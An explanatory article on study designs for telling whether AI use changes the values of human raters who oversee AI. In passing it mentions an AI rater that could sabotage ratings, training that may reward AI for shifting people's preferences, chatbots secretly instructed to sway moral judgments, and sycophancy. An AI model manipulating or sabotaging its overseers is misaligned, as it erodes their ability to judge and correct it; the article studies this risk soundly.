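# Attributing changes in human overseers' values to AI: graded exposure, randomized encouragement and staggered starts

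## Why a change in judges' verdicts is hard to blame on AI

An overseer of AI, or judge, is a person who gives verdicts on AI outputs, meaning ratings or decisions that a developer uses to train, correct or approve an AI system. Many overseers are paid raters who compare two chatbot answers and pick the better one. Others check facts or decide whether a finished model behaves acceptably. Many also use AI themselves, both on the job and outside it. If their verdicts shift over a year, AI may have changed what they count as good or acceptable, but their views may equally have shifted along with public opinion. Separating these two explanations is a problem in causal inference, the part of statistics that estimates a cause's effect by working out what would have happened without it.

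### Why developers depend on human verdicts

Raters need not be specialists. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) hired 475 people through Prolific, a website that supplies paid research participants, to check the accuracy of sentences written by Gemini models. The researchers screened them for general competence but not for fact-checking skill. Overall, an AI rater matched the reference labels 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for the humans.

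Jain and colleagues still expect developers to need people. On the 280 sentences where the AI rater was least confident, humans beat it by 71.3% to 60.5%. A more capable AI rater might also learn to sabotage the rating. And human values "continue to evolve", so someone has to keep asking people what they want. On matters of preference, they argue, humans are by definition more accurate than any AI. But if human verdicts are the standard, it is not obvious what to check them against when they change.

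A change in judges' standards would affect the assistants trained on their verdicts. As *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) describes, developers commonly train a "preference model" to predict which answers people prefer, then use its scores as the reward when they train the assistant. Developers now also train on data they generate from written specifications, but human feedback remains central. So if the judges have grown more permissive, the preference model will tend to reward more permissive answers.

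The usual quality checks would probably miss this. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) makes the same point about a different problem, raters under sustained strain. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the training method just described.) Developers test a preference model by its agreement with human preferences held back from training. If those preferences come from the same affected raters, the model passes. The paper doesn't establish how much strain alters models in practice, but the same reasoning applies to any influence that reaches the whole pool of raters. The statistical method in *Who Drifted* (2026) has a related gap. It checks an AI grader against human labels to tell whether the grader or the AI system it grades has changed, and it assumes that those labels stay valid. If the human standard shifts, the method still registers a disagreement, but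 this is no longer good evidence that the grader drifted.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) formalizes a problem with existing training methods, which treat human preferences as fixed. If AI can influence those preferences, the methods may reward it for doing so in ways the people concerned would not want. The paper compares eight definitions of alignment that allow for changing preferences and finds that each one either permits unwanted influence or is too cautious to be much use. Unwanted influence can arise without any intent to harm, since an assistant sincerely trying to help could produce a moral argument that is wrong but very persuasive.

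The change to measure is value drift, a change over time in what a judge counts as good or acceptable, as distinct from a change in knowledge, skill or use of the rating scale. People can revise their values for good reasons, so finding that AI caused a change does not settle whether the change was for the worse.

There is some direct evidence that talking to a chatbot can change moral judgments. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 people recruited at the University of Hong Kong to rate the immorality of acts such as a manager promoting a poorly performing relative. Each participant then discussed four of the scenarios with a chatbot that had hidden instructions to shift the rating, and four with a neutral one. Where the chatbot pushed for leniency, the average rating on the nine-point scale fell from 7.48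 to 6.98, and was 6.81 two weeks later. Where it pushed for strictness, as it did with 26 participants, the average rose from 3.19 to 4.44, and was 4.67 two weeks later. Ratings of the neutral scenarios did not change significantly.

These shifts are large, and Teng and colleagues report further analyses that rule out regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme ratings to move toward the middle when people are asked again. Those analyses were needed because the chatbot argued for leniency when the first rating was above the midpoint and for strictness when it was below, so regression would have moved ratings in the same direction as its arguments. Comparison with the neutral scenarios is a poor check for this, because they mixed high and low first ratings and would show little regression on average. The result is also limited to a chatbot instructed to persuade and a follow-up of two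 weeks, whereas overseers use their tools for months, usually without such instructions in place.

### Two verdicts, one of them never seen

In a hypothetical example, 5,200 judges repeatedly rate a fixed case panel, a set of cases that stays the same, without AI help. Over twelve months, their average verdict becomes 0.20 standard deviations (SD) more permissive, where SD measures how widely scores spread around their average. During those months, the judges also use AI outside the panel, some of them a great deal. How much of the 0.20 SD change is due to AI?

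Suppose one case in the panel involves a chatbot that helped a tenant write a threatening letter to a landlord. At the start of the year, a judge scores the acceptability of the chatbot's conduct 4 out of 10. After a year of working with AI, she scores it 6. If she would have scored it 5 after the same year without AI, then AI use accounts for one point of the two-point change, and the other point would have come anyway.

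At the end of the year, each judge has two possible verdicts, one with AI exposure and one without, but researchers can observe only one of them. Statisticians call the two verdicts potential outcomes and define the effect of AI on that judge as the difference between them. No amount of data on a single judge can reveal the missing verdict. Researchers can hope to estimate only an average effect over many judges, provided they find a group whose verdicts can stand in for the missing ones.

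For the pool as a whole, the arithmetic is

observed change = average effect of the judges' own AI use + background change

where background change means whatever would have happened to verdicts without the judges' own use of AI. The left side is 0.20. The right side could be 0.20 + 0, or 0.05 + 0.15. It could also be 0.30 − 0.10, if society was growing stricter while AI pushed the judges the other way. All of these produce the same data. Note also that background change is wider than "everything except AI". If newspapers and colleagues change a judge's mind about chatbots, that counts as background, even though AI is somewhere in the story.

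### Two comparisons that fail

Comparing verdicts before and after exposure to AI isolates the AI's effect only if the verdicts would otherwise have stayed the same, and there is good reason to think they seldom do. Jain and colleagues ran their fact-checking task in several waves with the same pool of raters. People working without assistance were right 75.1% of the time in the first wave and 82.7% in the last. Someone who had given the whole pool an AI assistant in between, and then compared the last wave with the first, could have credited the assistant with a gain of this size, even though unassisted raters showed it too. Jain and colleagues avoided this error by running a fresh unassisted group alongside the assisted ones in each later wave. In the final wave, the form of assistance that had helped most earlier gave no significant benefit over that group.

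Jain and colleagues measured accuracy, not values, but their study shows how far ratings can move while the task stays the same. They attribute the rise in accuracy to practice. *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026) studied a more subjective task, recognizing attempts at social influence in text. It found that agreement between annotators rose as the work went on, and cautiously interprets this as growing competence. A judge who has learned to spot manipulation will give different verdicts on manipulative answers even if they value honesty as much as before.

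Larger datasets do not solve this problem. Sharma and colleagues classified more than 500,000 conversations on which users of Anthropic's chatbot Claude had left feedback between late 2024 and late 2025. The share of conversations with the potential to distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions rose over the year, but the researchers could not attribute the increase to any single cause. It roughly coincided with the release of new models, but it was gradual, whereas a release should produce a jump. The mix of people leaving feedback may also have changed, or users may have become more willing to confide. The transcripts also could not show whether anyone's values had changed, because people rarely tell a chatbot about such changes.

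A different approach compares judges who chose to use AI with judges who did not. Both groups live through the same year, so general background change no longer confounds the comparison, but self-selection does. The gap between users and non-users equals the effect of AI on the users plus whatever gap would have existed anyway, and that second part can be large. *Bias in the Loop* (2025), a study of people correcting AI-suggested labels, found that annotators with a more favorable view of AI let more of its errors stand. If such people are also the ones who take up AI tools, users will look more deferential than non-users before the tools have had time to affect them.

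An analyst could compare changes instead of levels, checking whether permissiveness rose more over the year among AI users than among non-users. This removes any constant difference between the groups, but it does not help if the people who take up AI were already changing faster. That seems quite likely, because someone quick to try new tools may also be quick to accept new norms. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists differences in motivation among AI adopters, and organizational changes that happen at the same time, as things that can look like an effect of AI when there is none.

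### What a randomized split fixes, and what it leaves

A coin toss could assign each of the 5,200 judges to work with AI or without it for twelve months. The toss is unrelated to who likes AI or whose views were already changing, so the two groups differ at the start only by chance. With about 2,600 people in each group, those differences are small, typically around 0.03 SD. Elections, scandals and practice with the panel affect both groups in the same way on average. The verdicts of the group without AI therefore estimate what the AI group's verdicts would have been, on average, without AI. The gap between the groups at month twelve estimates the average effect of AI use, as long as judges in one group do not influence judges in the other.

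Using a coin flip to decide which judges use AI (heads) and which go without (tails) is a great improvement, and in principle it can show whether AI changed their verdicts, but it is hard to find people for the tails group. Teng and colleagues cite an estimate of 900 million weekly users for ChatGPT alone. A study can keep a judge from using AI at work, but it can hardly stop her from using it elsewhere. If everyone in the heads group uses AI, half of the tails group does too, and the effect is the same for everybody, the gap between the groups is half the true effect.

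People also resist their assignments. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tried to measure how much AI speeds up software developers. The 57 developers in its study submitted tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly allowed or forbade AI for each task. A growing share of developers declined to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI, though a cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably contributed. Of those who joined, 30% to 50% said they held back some tasks they did not want to do without AI. Some left tasks unfinished when METR forbade AI, and one developer completed none of those tasks. METR judged the resulting estimates unreliable.

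When people refuse to join a study before random assignment, the result describes a narrower group, while tasks abandoned after assignment bias the comparison itself because the two groups no longer contain the same kinds of work. METR could randomize tasks, but a study of lasting values has to randomize people because a judge cannot reset her values between cases. METR expects that randomizing whole developers would make the refusal problem worse.

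Even if every judge follows their assignment, an experiment with two groups measures only the difference between those two conditions. It cannot show whether one hour of AI use a week would have as much effect as twenty, or whether a search tool would have as much effect as a chatbot that argues.

If all exposed judges start using AI on the same date, the effect of length of use cannot be separated from the effect of something that happened at the same time. For example, judges who begin in January all reach their sixth month of exposure in June. Suppose the gap between the exposed and unexposed groups widens that month. Six months may be how long AI use takes to change a person, or the developer may have updated the model in June, and the new version would have had the same effect on a beginner. Comparing the groups removes background change, but it does not show which explanation is right.

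Three designs address these faults. In graded exposure, researchers randomly assign judges to different amounts or kinds of AI use, so they can compare more use with less without requiring anyone to abstain. In randomized encouragement, all judges are free to use AI or not, but a randomly chosen group gets a nudge that makes use more likely, such as free access, payment or reminders. In a staggered start, groups of judges begin using AI on different, randomly chosen dates, so in any given month some have used it longer than others.

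As of December 2026, no published study appears to have applied any of these three designs to the values of working AI overseers. The evidence on how the designs perform comes from voters, students, researchers and other users of AI. One of the closest experiments on annotators, *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025), tested three forms of AI assistance against unassisted controls with 410 annotators on subjective labeling tasks. Annotators readily took the AI's suggestions, which changed the overall distribution of labels, and AI models scored better when the researchers graded them against the AI-assisted labels. But those annotators saw the suggestions as they worked, and the experiment did not test whether they would have judged differently a month later without them.

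## Measuring verdicts so that a change can be read as a change in values

All three designs compare verdicts, so they need a measure that changes when, and only when, a judge's values change. Everyday ratings don't meet this requirement, because the AI outputs a judge sees in December differ from those she saw in January, and a higher average may only mean that the outputs got better. A fixed case panel removes this problem by having judges score the same cases each time, but a person can still give the same case a new score for reasons that have little to do with values.

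### Building a fixed case panel

Researchers keep everything about a panel case fixed: the user's request, the AI's answer, the question to the judge, the rating scale and the page layout. Judges rate the case at the start of the study and again at intervals, each time without an AI assistant or an AI-suggested score. The panel is meant to measure the judge's own standard, and a verdict she gives with AI help mixes her standard with the AI's.

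Judges should not know which cases will come back, since they might then try to be consistent. So researchers scatter the panel cases among new ones, in the same format and in shuffled order. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) did this in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, where they put one human-written research idea into the same template as a set of AI-generated ones and did not tell participants that it would return.

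People can still recognize a hidden case. In the invented example, a judge who remembers giving the tenant's threatening letter a 4 may give it a 4 again to be consistent, and the panel then understates the change. To reduce this risk, researchers can use parallel forms, which are two sets of cases matched in pairs. The tenant's letter in form A might correspond to an employee's threatening letter to a manager in form B. A random half of the judges rates A first and B later, and the other half does the reverse. If the cases in B naturally score 0.3 points higher, judges who go from A to B show a false rise of 0.3 and those who go from B to A show a false fall of 0.3, so the errors cancel in the average. Parallel forms add noise because no two cases match exactly, so it is worth keeping some exact repeats as well.

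To find matching cases, researchers can ask people outside the study to rate a larger pool of cases. Speerforck, Jürgensen and colleagues (2024), in *‘Concept creep’ in perceptions of mental illness*, had 1,031 people in Germany rate how far short descriptions of behavior represented mental illness, then kept the 240 descriptions on which raters differed least. A values panel also needs some contested cases, since verdicts on those can change more.

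People's verdicts on an unchanged case can shift without any change in their values. An answer that impressed them in January may look clumsy by December, once they are used to better models. This probably affects cases about conduct, such as whether the chatbot should have helped with a letter at all, less than cases about quality.

### How far verdicts wander on their own

Zhang and colleagues in effect ran a panel with a single case. Sixty-three active researchers from six departments at Duke University completed two waves of ratings, typically about three weeks apart. In each wave they rated six AI-generated ideas and the same human-written control idea, which came from a published paper close to their field but not their own. They scored each idea on eight dimensions, such as originality and clarity, and gave it an overall score from 0 to 10.

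The control idea's average overall score rose by 0.44 points, with a 95% interval from -0.12 to 1.01. The interval includes zero, so despite the paper's title, the study does not establish that the group's standards changed. The result also depended on how the researchers handled outliers. Across eight versions of the analysis, the rise ranged from 0.31 to 0.48 points and was statistically significant in only some of them.

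The evidence that individuals were inconsistent is much firmer. Test-retest reliability is, roughly, the share of the variation in scores that comes from stable differences and not from changes between one occasion and the next. It equals 1 if everyone repeats their first score exactly. For the control idea's overall score it was 0.586, with an interval from 0.348 to 0.759. From this Zhang and colleagues calculated how far one person's score must move before anyone should take the change seriously:

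smallest trustworthy change = 1.96 × √2 × 1.585 ≈ 4.4 points

Here 1.585 is the typical error in a single rating, √2 accounts for the error in each of the two ratings being compared, and 1.96 sets the confidence level at 95%. If the invented judge's ratings were this noisy, her move from 4 to 6 on the tenant's letter could easily be chance. Averaging over many cases and judges reduces the noise, so the number of judges a study needs depends on how reliable the panel is.

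The study also shows how drift can mislead a developer. After the first wave, the researchers tuned an AI evaluator to the human ratings and used it to select the second wave's AI ideas from the same pool of candidates. The new selection scored 0.29 points higher than the old one, but ratings of the unchanged control idea rose by 0.44. When the researchers subtracted each participant's change on the control idea, the gain became a loss of 0.156, with an interval from -0.766 to 0.454.

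So the apparent gain disappeared, although the interval is wide enough to include a real gain of 0.29. The subtraction is also valid only if a participant's leniency toward a published human idea drifts by the same amount as their leniency toward AI ideas, and a single control idea is not enough to test this.

The study shows that ratings of the control idea were unstable, but it can't show whether exposure to AI ideas caused the rise. Every participant saw AI ideas in both waves, so there was no comparison group that rated the control idea without seeing them. The AI ideas scored well below the human control idea, which may have looked better by contrast after a run of weaker ones. Participants may also have grown used to the form, or read something relevant between waves. To check the effect of familiarity, Zhang and colleagues had 24 other researchers rate an identical set of seven ideas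 twice. Scores rose by only 0.13 points, with an interval from -0.24 to 0.51. This is some evidence against familiarity, but the group was small and its members saw AI ideas too.

Zhang and colleagues also estimated how much weight each dimension carried in the overall score, and found no significant change between waves. These weights come closer to measuring values, because they should change if judges come to care less about honesty and more about helpfulness. Sixty-three people are too few to rule out modest changes, but an overseer study could use the same method. If some panel cases are honest but unhelpful and others are helpful but dishonest, researchers can estimate the weight of each quality in every wave.

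### Five reasons for a changed verdict

Suppose a large panel shows beyond reasonable doubt that judges now score the tenant's letter higher than they did a year ago. The rise has at least five possible explanations, and each requires a different kind of item.

| What changed | Why the letter might score higher | Items that help reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Values | The judge now cares more about helping the tenant than about sparing the landlord a threat | Cases with all relevant facts stipulated |
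| Factual beliefs | She has come to believe that such letters rarely lead to violence | The same case with and without the fact stated |
| Skill | She now notices that the letter threatens only a lawsuit | Items with known answers |
| Use of the scale | Her 6 now means what her 4 used to mean | Anchor items |
| Deference in the moment | She is unsure and goes along with the AI | Cases with a deliberately wrong AI verdict |

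A stipulated version of the letter case might state that the landlord kept the deposit illegally, that the letter threatened only legal action and that nobody was harmed. If scores rise on the open version but stay flat on the stipulated one, the judge's beliefs about the world, rather than her values, have probably changed. If both rise equally, a change in beliefs about the stipulated facts is a poor explanation. This comparison relies on judges accepting the stated facts, but people read their own assumptions into stories, so a short comprehension question after the case is useful.

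Items with known answers measure skill. For a values panel, these are questions about what is in the case, such as whether a letter threatens violence or a chatbot's answer contains a false claim. They should vary in difficulty, because a panel with only easy items could miss a large gain in a harder skill. In *Bias in the Loop*, annotators who checked AI-suggested emissions figures against tables from company reports caught 82% of errors such as a mistyped digit, but only 31% of those that required an understanding of the reporting rules.

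The rise in unaided accuracy that Jain and colleagues found between their first and last waves of fact-checking came from items of this type. The researchers explain it by practice on their own and other teams' fact-checking tasks, which is plausible. But accuracy would also have risen without any learning if weaker raters had dropped out between the waves, and the paper does not report how many people took part in both. With a panel that tracks individuals, researchers can settle the matter by calculating the change only for judges who rated in both waves, then checking whether those who left had started out different.

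Anchor items are cases on which we have little reason to expect values to change, such as a chatbot that mocks a grieving user or one that politely corrects a spelling mistake. If ratings of contested cases rise by 0.5 points over the year and ratings of the anchors rise by 0.3, 0.3 of the rise probably reflects raters using the scale more loosely, leaving 0.2 to explain. Anchors work best slightly inside the ends of the scale, because the rating of a case at 0 can only go up.

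The weak point is the assumption that judges' values about the anchors stayed the same. If judges really became more tolerant of everything, subtracting the anchors removes part of the change that researchers want to find. Asking judges which of two cases is worse avoids the scale, but it would also miss a uniform shift in tolerance, because the order of the cases would stay the same.

Deference is easy to mistake for agreement. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) reanalyzed an earlier experiment in which people who could consult a language model answered questions better than either people or the model alone. The original researchers had suggested that participants did well partly by cross-examining the model. But on questions of factual knowledge, participants who went beyond one exchange with the model were less likely to be right. Recchia and colleagues think part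 of the success came from a simpler strategy, in which people answered for themselves when they knew the answer and went along with the model when they didn't. This works as long as people know things the model does not. As models improve, people who use this strategy end up just accepting the model's answers, which provides no real oversight.

A judge who follows this strategy will agree with AI more often as she becomes less sure of herself, even if her values stay the same. Having judges decide without the AI on screen removes most of this problem, provided they don't open a chatbot in another window. In one of their experiments, Recchia and colleagues told 106 freelancers not to use generative AI during a research task and had them record their screens. A panel study could do the same.

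The experiment also shows why hiding the AI's verdict may not be enough. The freelancers read an AI's answer to a difficult question, for example on surgery or contract law, then researched the question online for about 20 minutes and became more confident in the answer, even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favor information that fits one's existing beliefs, and warn that something similar could happen whenever judges can guess what the model would claim. In a panel case, the chatbot's conduct already implies that helping was fine, and a judge who has come to trust chatbots may assume it had good reasons. Researchers can test this by describing the same conduct as a human assistant's in a random half of the copies. If scores rise only where the label is "chatbot", either trust in AI has grown or judges now hold AI to a different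 standard, and the second would be a change in values.

To measure deference directly, researchers can add a separate block of cases with known answers and show an AI verdict with each, making some of the verdicts deliberately wrong. They can then look for the pattern that Jain and colleagues found. On difficult sentences where the AI assistant was right, raters who saw its evidence, reasoning and judgments were correct 86% of the time, against 71.3% for raters without help. Where it was wrong, they did significantly worse than unaided raters. This block should come after the main panel so that the AI's verdicts cannot influence the raters' unaided verdicts.

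No item in the table isolates values, so a change in values has to be inferred from a shift in verdicts that persists when the facts are stipulated, is larger than the shift on the anchors, and appears among judges whose skill has not changed, with no AI in view.

### When clear cases become rare

A shift in verdicts can pass all these checks and still be caused by a change in how often each kind of case appears. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, showed 21 students a series of 1,000 dots, ranging from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each was blue. After 200 dots, they made blue ones rarer for some of the students. Those students began to call dots blue that they would have rejected earlier.

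In further experiments, the effect persisted when the researchers told participants that blue dots would become rarer, asked them to be consistent, or even paid them for consistency. When blue dots became more common, the effect reversed and participants became less willing to call a dot blue.

The same thing happened with a moral judgment. Participants acted as an ethics board and decided whether to allow each of 240 proposed studies. When clearly unethical proposals became rare, participants rejected more of the ambiguous ones. Levari and colleagues use the term "prevalence-induced concept change" for this widening of a category when its clear examples become rare.

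AI can cause this without advising or persuading anyone. Better models produce fewer flagrant failures, so judges see fewer of them. Developers may also use AI to sort the queue. In Jain and colleagues' scheme, the AI rater settles the cases where its confidence is high, and people see only 280 of the 1,918 sentences. If sorting removes the clear violations, a judge may start to reject borderline answers that she used to accept. If it removes harmless answers instead, violations make up more of what she sees, and the reversed effect would make her more permissive. In principle, a filter that removes harmless answers could produce the entire 0.20 SD shift in the invented pool.

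How strongly this would affect working overseers is uncertain, because later studies have found limits to the effect. Speerforck and colleagues asked 138 students to judge which descriptions were signs of mental illness. For about half the students, they gradually cut the share of clear cases from a third to about 4%. These students' concept of mental illness widened, but only slightly, and the researchers calculated that a study of this size had only a 65% chance of detecting such an effect. In *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, Albrecht and Spektor (2025) cite work that found the effect in judgments of women's body size but not men's, and evidence that it shrinks or disappears if the remaining examples of the rare category become more extreme.

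This last finding fits range-frequency theory, an older account in which people judge a case by where it falls between the extremes they have recently seen and by how it ranks among the other cases. When most dots are purple, a dot between blue and purple ranks as one of the bluest. If the few remaining blue dots are bluer than before, the range stretches and the in-between dot no longer stands out as blue.

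Feedback can reverse the effect. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments in which people who learned after each case whether they were right became more reluctant to report the rare category, and so missed more real instances. Without feedback, people either widened the category or did not shift. Experience may also matter. In *Hip fracture or not?*, novices were more willing to report a fracture when fractures were rare, whereas experts were more willing when fractures were common. Overseers are more likely to widen a category, because questions of value have no established right answers against which to give feedback. But a developer who scores overseers on their agreement with colleagues gives them a kind of feedback, which could make them more reluctant to report the rare category.

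Whether the result counts as value drift depends partly on how the term is defined. The judge now counts different things as acceptable, but if her standard reverts when the old mix of cases returns, she has not changed her mind in any lasting sense. Albrecht and Spektor consider it unclear whether the effect restructures people's categories or only reflects the cases they have just seen.

Researchers can at least keep the panel from creating the effect itself by surrounding the panel cases with new cases that contain the same share of clear violations in every wave and for every judge. They can also open each session with a standard set of warm-up cases, so that all judges come to the panel with the same recent examples in mind. But if the shift is only a short-lived contrast with the day's work, the warm-up may erase it, and the panel will then understate how differently judges behave on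 the job. Giving the warm-up to a random half of the judges would show how much difference it makes.

It also helps to log the cases each judge sees at work between waves, including how many are clear violations. If verdicts shift most among judges whose mix of cases changed most, the mix may be the cause. But a developer may also send different cases to different judges for reasons connected with how they rate, so researchers need to assign the mix at random to find out whether it caused the shift.

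## Assigning different amounts and kinds of AI exposure

Researchers can vary how much AI each judge uses, or what kind, and see whether verdicts on a fixed case panel vary with it. They randomly assign each judge a dose, meaning the amount or strength of her exposure. Judges with the same dose form an arm of the study.

### What researchers can vary

The simplest dose is time. In the invented pool of 5,200 judges, a random draw could put 1,300 judges in each of four arms, which use an AI assistant for 2, 6, 10 or 14 hours a week. This comes closest to the question of how much AI use changes verdicts, but it is hard to enforce, since a judge in the 2-hour arm may use a chatbot all evening at home. Researchers should log the actual hours but compare the arms as the draw created them, because actual hours are partly the judge's own choice. (Payments or reminders can also raise use without fixing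 it, but they call for a different analysis.)

A study can instead keep the hours the same and vary a trait of the model, such as how much it flatters or how readily it offers moral opinions. The researchers set the trait, so judges can't easily change how much of it they are exposed to. But because every arm uses AI for the same amount of time, the study measures only the effect of the trait, not the effect of AI use as a whole. If extra flattery makes no difference, AI may still be changing verdicts in some other way.

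Researchers can also vary the direction of the AI's influence by giving one arm an assistant that argues for leniency and another arm one that argues for strictness.

### Testing for a trend and for a curve

The doses should be far enough apart to make a difference, and at least one should match what judges already do, so that the results apply to ordinary work. Very strong doses may not have the intended effect, so it is worth testing the doses before the main study. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) describes trying to make a language model more or less altruistic by steering, which means adding a fixed pattern of numbers to the model's internal activity. In games where the model had up to $100 to share, steering toward altruism made it more generous. Steering away from altruism made it slightly more selfish at first, but beyond a certain strength its offers in two of the games went up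 again. A study that used one of these extreme settings as its "least generous" dose would have had its arms in the wrong order.

Once the results are in, a standard way to describe them is to fit an equation:

average change in verdicts = a + b × dose + c × dose²

where dose is measured from the middle of its range. If b differs from zero by more than chance would explain, there is a trend. If c does, there is a curve. With four equally spaced arms, there is also a simple check for a curve, which is to compare the average of the two middle arms with the average of the two end arms. On a straight line these are equal.

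The table shows three invented results for the four arms. Each figure is the change in verdicts over the year, in standard deviations, relative to the 2-hour arm.

| Result | 2 hours | 6 hours | 10 hours | 14 hours | Trend from 2 to 14 hours | Middle arms minus end arms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady rise | 0 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0 |
| Early rise, then level | 0 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.05 |
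| Hump | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |

With 1,300 judges in each arm, the typical chance error is about 0.037 SD for the trend and 0.028 SD for the difference between middle and end arms. We should take a result seriously only if it is at least about twice its chance error. The steady rise and the hump would both meet that threshold, but the bend in the second row probably wouldn't. Even 5,200 judges may therefore be too few to tell an effect that levels off from one that keeps growing.

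If the researchers expected a straight line, they would do better to put 2,600 judges in the 2-hour arm and 2,600 in the 14-hour arm. This would cut the chance error in the trend to 0.028 SD. But if the true relationship were the hump in the third row, they would find no difference between the two arms.

A difference between two randomly assigned arms already rules out background change, apart from chance. A smooth rise across several arms is also evidence that the dose itself is responsible. Suppose judges in the heavy-use arm had to attend a training session that made them more permissive. With two arms, this would look just like an effect of AI use. With four arms, if every arm but the lightest, at 2 hours, attended the session, permissiveness would rise once after that arm and then stay flat. Chance is also less likely to produce a rise across several arms. If AI had no effect, four arms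 would have only a 1 in 24 chance of lining up in order of dose.

This argument does not rule out other causes that increase with the dose. Judges who spend 14 hours a week with an AI assistant may spend less time talking to colleagues, and losing those conversations could change their verdicts. That change would still be an effect of being assigned more AI, but not of the AI's arguments.

### Five strengths of a relationship-seeking chatbot

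The most thorough dose study of this kind so far measured attachment to chatbots. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) steered a language model, Llama-3.1-70B, to be more or less relationship-seeking. At the warm end, the model joked, claimed to have emotions and experiences, and told users about "itself". At the cold end, it was formal and distant. The study used five steering strengths (−1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1), where 0 is the unsteered model.

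To calibrate this dose, Kirk and colleagues first ran automated tests of steering strengths from −20 to 20. The model stayed reasonably coherent only between about −2 and 2. Between −1 and 1, it also did about as well as the unsteered model on most tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. They then had 297 people try the five versions. How relationship-seeking the model seemed increased linearly with steering strength, while its coherence showed no significant trend. So if people dislike the warmest version, incoherence is probably not the reason.

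Kirk and colleagues also tested whether users could change their own dose. When simulated users asked for a colder tone, models given only written instructions to be warm dropped by 3.9 to 4.5 points on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking, while strongly steered models moved by less than 0.25 points. The unsteered model was as easy to change as the instructed ones, so its users' dose was less certain. This is one reason the researchers left it out of their main comparison, which was between the two warm versions and the two cold ones.

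The calibration also showed that the model's score for sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, rose from 36.9% to 88.6% as steering went from −1.5 to 1.5. The dose therefore mixed warmth with sycophancy, and a trend in people's responses can't show which of the two caused it. This would matter in a study of overseers because a sycophantic assistant might entrench each overseer's existing views, while a warm one might make overseers more forgiving of chatbots.

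In the main trial, 2,028 adults, representative of the UK population, talked to one of the five versions for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomly assigned each person to discuss either personal and emotional topics or UK policy, and gave the model a memory of earlier conversations for only some participants. Combining the three factors made 20 conditions. Everyone counts toward the comparison for each factor, so the trial did not need 20 times as many people.

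Participants rated the warm versions 7.4 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, and 5.4 points more likable. But when Kirk and colleagues compared a straight line with curves that included squared and cubed terms, the best-supported was a curve that peaked at a strength of 0.5 and fell again at 1. Sadness when conversations ended, one sign of attachment, was 6 points higher with the warm versions overall, but the moderately warm version produced the most attachment. Since the trial included no strengths between 0 and 0.5 or between 0.5 and 1, the true peak could lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The researchers estimated that the median model released in 2025 had a strength of 0.28.

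The effects also changed over time. In the first session, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, but by the twentieth the gap had shrunk to 4 points, as people grew tired of the warm versions and came to like the cold ones more. Sadness at the end of conversations also increased over those weeks, and faster with warmer versions, though most of the increase came in the final week, when participants were about to lose access. A study that stopped after one session would have overestimated how appealing warmth is and missed the growth in attachment. An overseer study should therefore give the panel several times, not only at the end.

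None of these outcomes is a value. The closest are beliefs about AI consciousness, which Kirk and colleagues measured at the end of the month. On a 100-point scale, people who had talked to the warm versions scored 11 points higher on the belief that AI seems conscious than people who had talked to the cold ones. They also scored 4.9 points higher on the belief that AI really is conscious and can feel things such as pleasure and pain. A straight line fitted this second belief best, making it a rare example of a steady rise with a randomized dose. Whether AI is conscious is a question of fact, but a judge who changes her mind about it may well give a different verdict on a user who torments a chatbot for fun.

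Kirk and colleagues asked about consciousness only at the end. Random assignment keeps the comparison valid, but without a first measurement, we can't tell how much anyone's beliefs changed. The 4.9-point gap may be partly because the cold versions made people more skeptical. If the relationship is linear, about half of the gap is between the cold versions and the unsteered model. The study also doesn't show whether the difference lasted after the conversations stopped.

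A separate group of 1,506 people had one conversation and answered the same questions a month later. In this group, the difference between the warm and cold versions was only 0.63 points and not significant, which suggests that one conversation is not enough to shift such beliefs. This evidence is somewhat weaker because people were not randomly assigned to one conversation or a month of them. Both groups came from the same pool of recruits, but people willing to talk to a chatbot every weekday for a month may already be more open to its influence.

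The difference between the groups matters more when the researchers compare them directly. At the end of the study, participants could choose to say goodbye to their chatbot, which took extra time. In the four-week group, 43.9% did so, compared with 28.0% in the group that had one conversation. Kirk and colleagues point out that this doesn't prove repeated use caused the higher rate. Randomly assigning participants to different numbers of sessions would have shown whether it did.

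The paper does not report whether a month of discussing UK policy changed anyone's political views. Participants also discussed moral dilemmas with the chatbot every week, in a task designed to measure persuasion, but Kirk and colleagues leave the results on influence to a separate paper. Those results would be much more informative about value drift than the results on attachment.

### Why a flat or humped curve can hide an effect

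The goodbyes also show how a single comparison can miss differences between arms. On average, the warm and cold versions did not differ significantly in how many people said goodbye, but the five arms did differ. Goodbyes were most common with the moderately warm version. Averaging over the cold versions hid that goodbyes were also fairly common with the coldest one, perhaps because people were curious how such a formal system would respond.

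A flat curve is harder to interpret because it may mean that the dose has no effect or that even the lightest dose has its full effect. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, people saw the warm versions as more of a friend and less of a tool, by 14.5 points. This difference was already there at the first measurement, after a week, and did not change significantly afterward. If the researchers had varied only the length of exposure, from one week to four, they would probably have found a flat line and might have concluded that using a chatbot doesn't affect how people see it. The lightest dose should therefore be as close to zero as judges will accept.

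The line can also be flat because the arms barely differed in how much AI they actually used. If judges in the 2-hour arm use AI for another eight hours at home, and judges in the 14-hour arm skip some of their hours, the study compares 10 hours with perhaps 11. Researchers could detect this from usage logs, at least for the tools they can see.

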